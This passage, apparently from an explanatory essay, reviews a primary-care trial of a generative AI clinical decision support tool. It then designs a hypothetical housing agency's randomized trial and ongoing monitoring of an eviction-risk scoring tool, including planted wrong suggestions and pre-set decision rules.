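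That trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used no extra incentives to promote the tool. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had it. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts and partly followed another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases, so clinicians still left a good deal of useful advice unused.

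The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network. If some clinicians in its control group had already learned from the tool, their better habits would have reduced the difference between the groups. The larger problem is that treatment rarely fails in primary care, where most patients recover anyway. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people, nearly 15 times as many as this one analysed.

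### A plan for a hypothetical agency

Suppose a city housing agency gets 12,000 requests a year from tenants who are behind on their rent. Its 40 caseworkers choose 3,000 households for intensive help, meaning a home visit and a negotiated repayment plan. The agency is considering a tool that scores each household's risk of eviction and suggests whom to help. Court records show evictions among both the households it helps and those it turns away, so the agency can measure the outcome for everyone.

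For the first two months, the agency runs the tool without showing staff its suggestions. The agency checks whether the tool picks households that caseworkers would have missed, and whether its suggestions come early enough to be useful. If the tool passes, the agency begins a one-year trial.

Eight caseworkers, chosen at random, work without the tool all year. The other 32 see the score and suggestion in a random half of their cases, about 4,800 of 9,600. The agency divides the places for intensive help equally between the two halves, because households with visible scores might otherwise take places from those with hidden scores. The software stores the hidden suggestions for later comparison. The eight caseworkers without the tool provide a rough check on whether the others apply what they learn from it even when the score is hidden.

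In a random fifth of the 9,600 cases, caseworkers record a provisional decision before they know whether they will see the score, so that the agency can tell which decisions the score changes. The agency also plants 100 wrong suggestions over the year, and 100 correct ones for comparison. If staff catch 60 of the wrong suggestions, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 69%.

The agency then counts evictions within six months of each request. If 20% of households are normally evicted, the difference in eviction rates between the two halves has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which may be too wide to detect the score's effect. Suppose that in every 100 cases the score moves help from 5 households to 5 others, and each switch prevents 0.2 evictions on average. The eviction rate would fall by 1 percentage point, and the trial would have only about a one-in-four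 chance of detecting the change. A four-in-five chance would require about 50,000 cases, or more than five years at this rate. The agency should therefore invite other cities to join and decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear.

Before the trial begins, it writes down conditions such as these:

| Result | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Decisions match the suggestion less than 2 points more often when caseworkers see it, and the early judgements show few changes | Withdraws the tool, unless it saves enough time to pay for itself |
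| Evictions are higher with the score, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Withdraws the tool |
| Evictions are lower with the score, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Keeps the tool, but still hides the score in 5% of cases |
| The interval for evictions includes zero, but the score changes decisions and staff catch most planted errors | Extends the trial, if possible with other cities |
| Staff catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Reduces caseloads or changes what the tool shows, then withdraws it if a second test is no better |
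| The supplier changes the model, or the city changes its eviction rules | Runs the tool hidden for two months before showing it again |

The agency checks evictions once during the trial and stops early only if the 99% interval shows harm. If it checked every month by the usual 95% standard, it would be much more likely to stop because of a chance fluctuation. It also compares results across groups of tenants, since some could be harmed even if the average improves.

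Monitoring has to continue after the trial. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Price's proposal that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work once it is on the market. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says somebody also needs to monitor how well the person and the AI perform together. The housing agency can do this by comparing the 5% of cases in which it hides the score with the other 95%. With 600 hidden-score cases a year, the comparison would soon reveal a large change in how caseworkers use the tool but would take many years to detect a small change in evictions.
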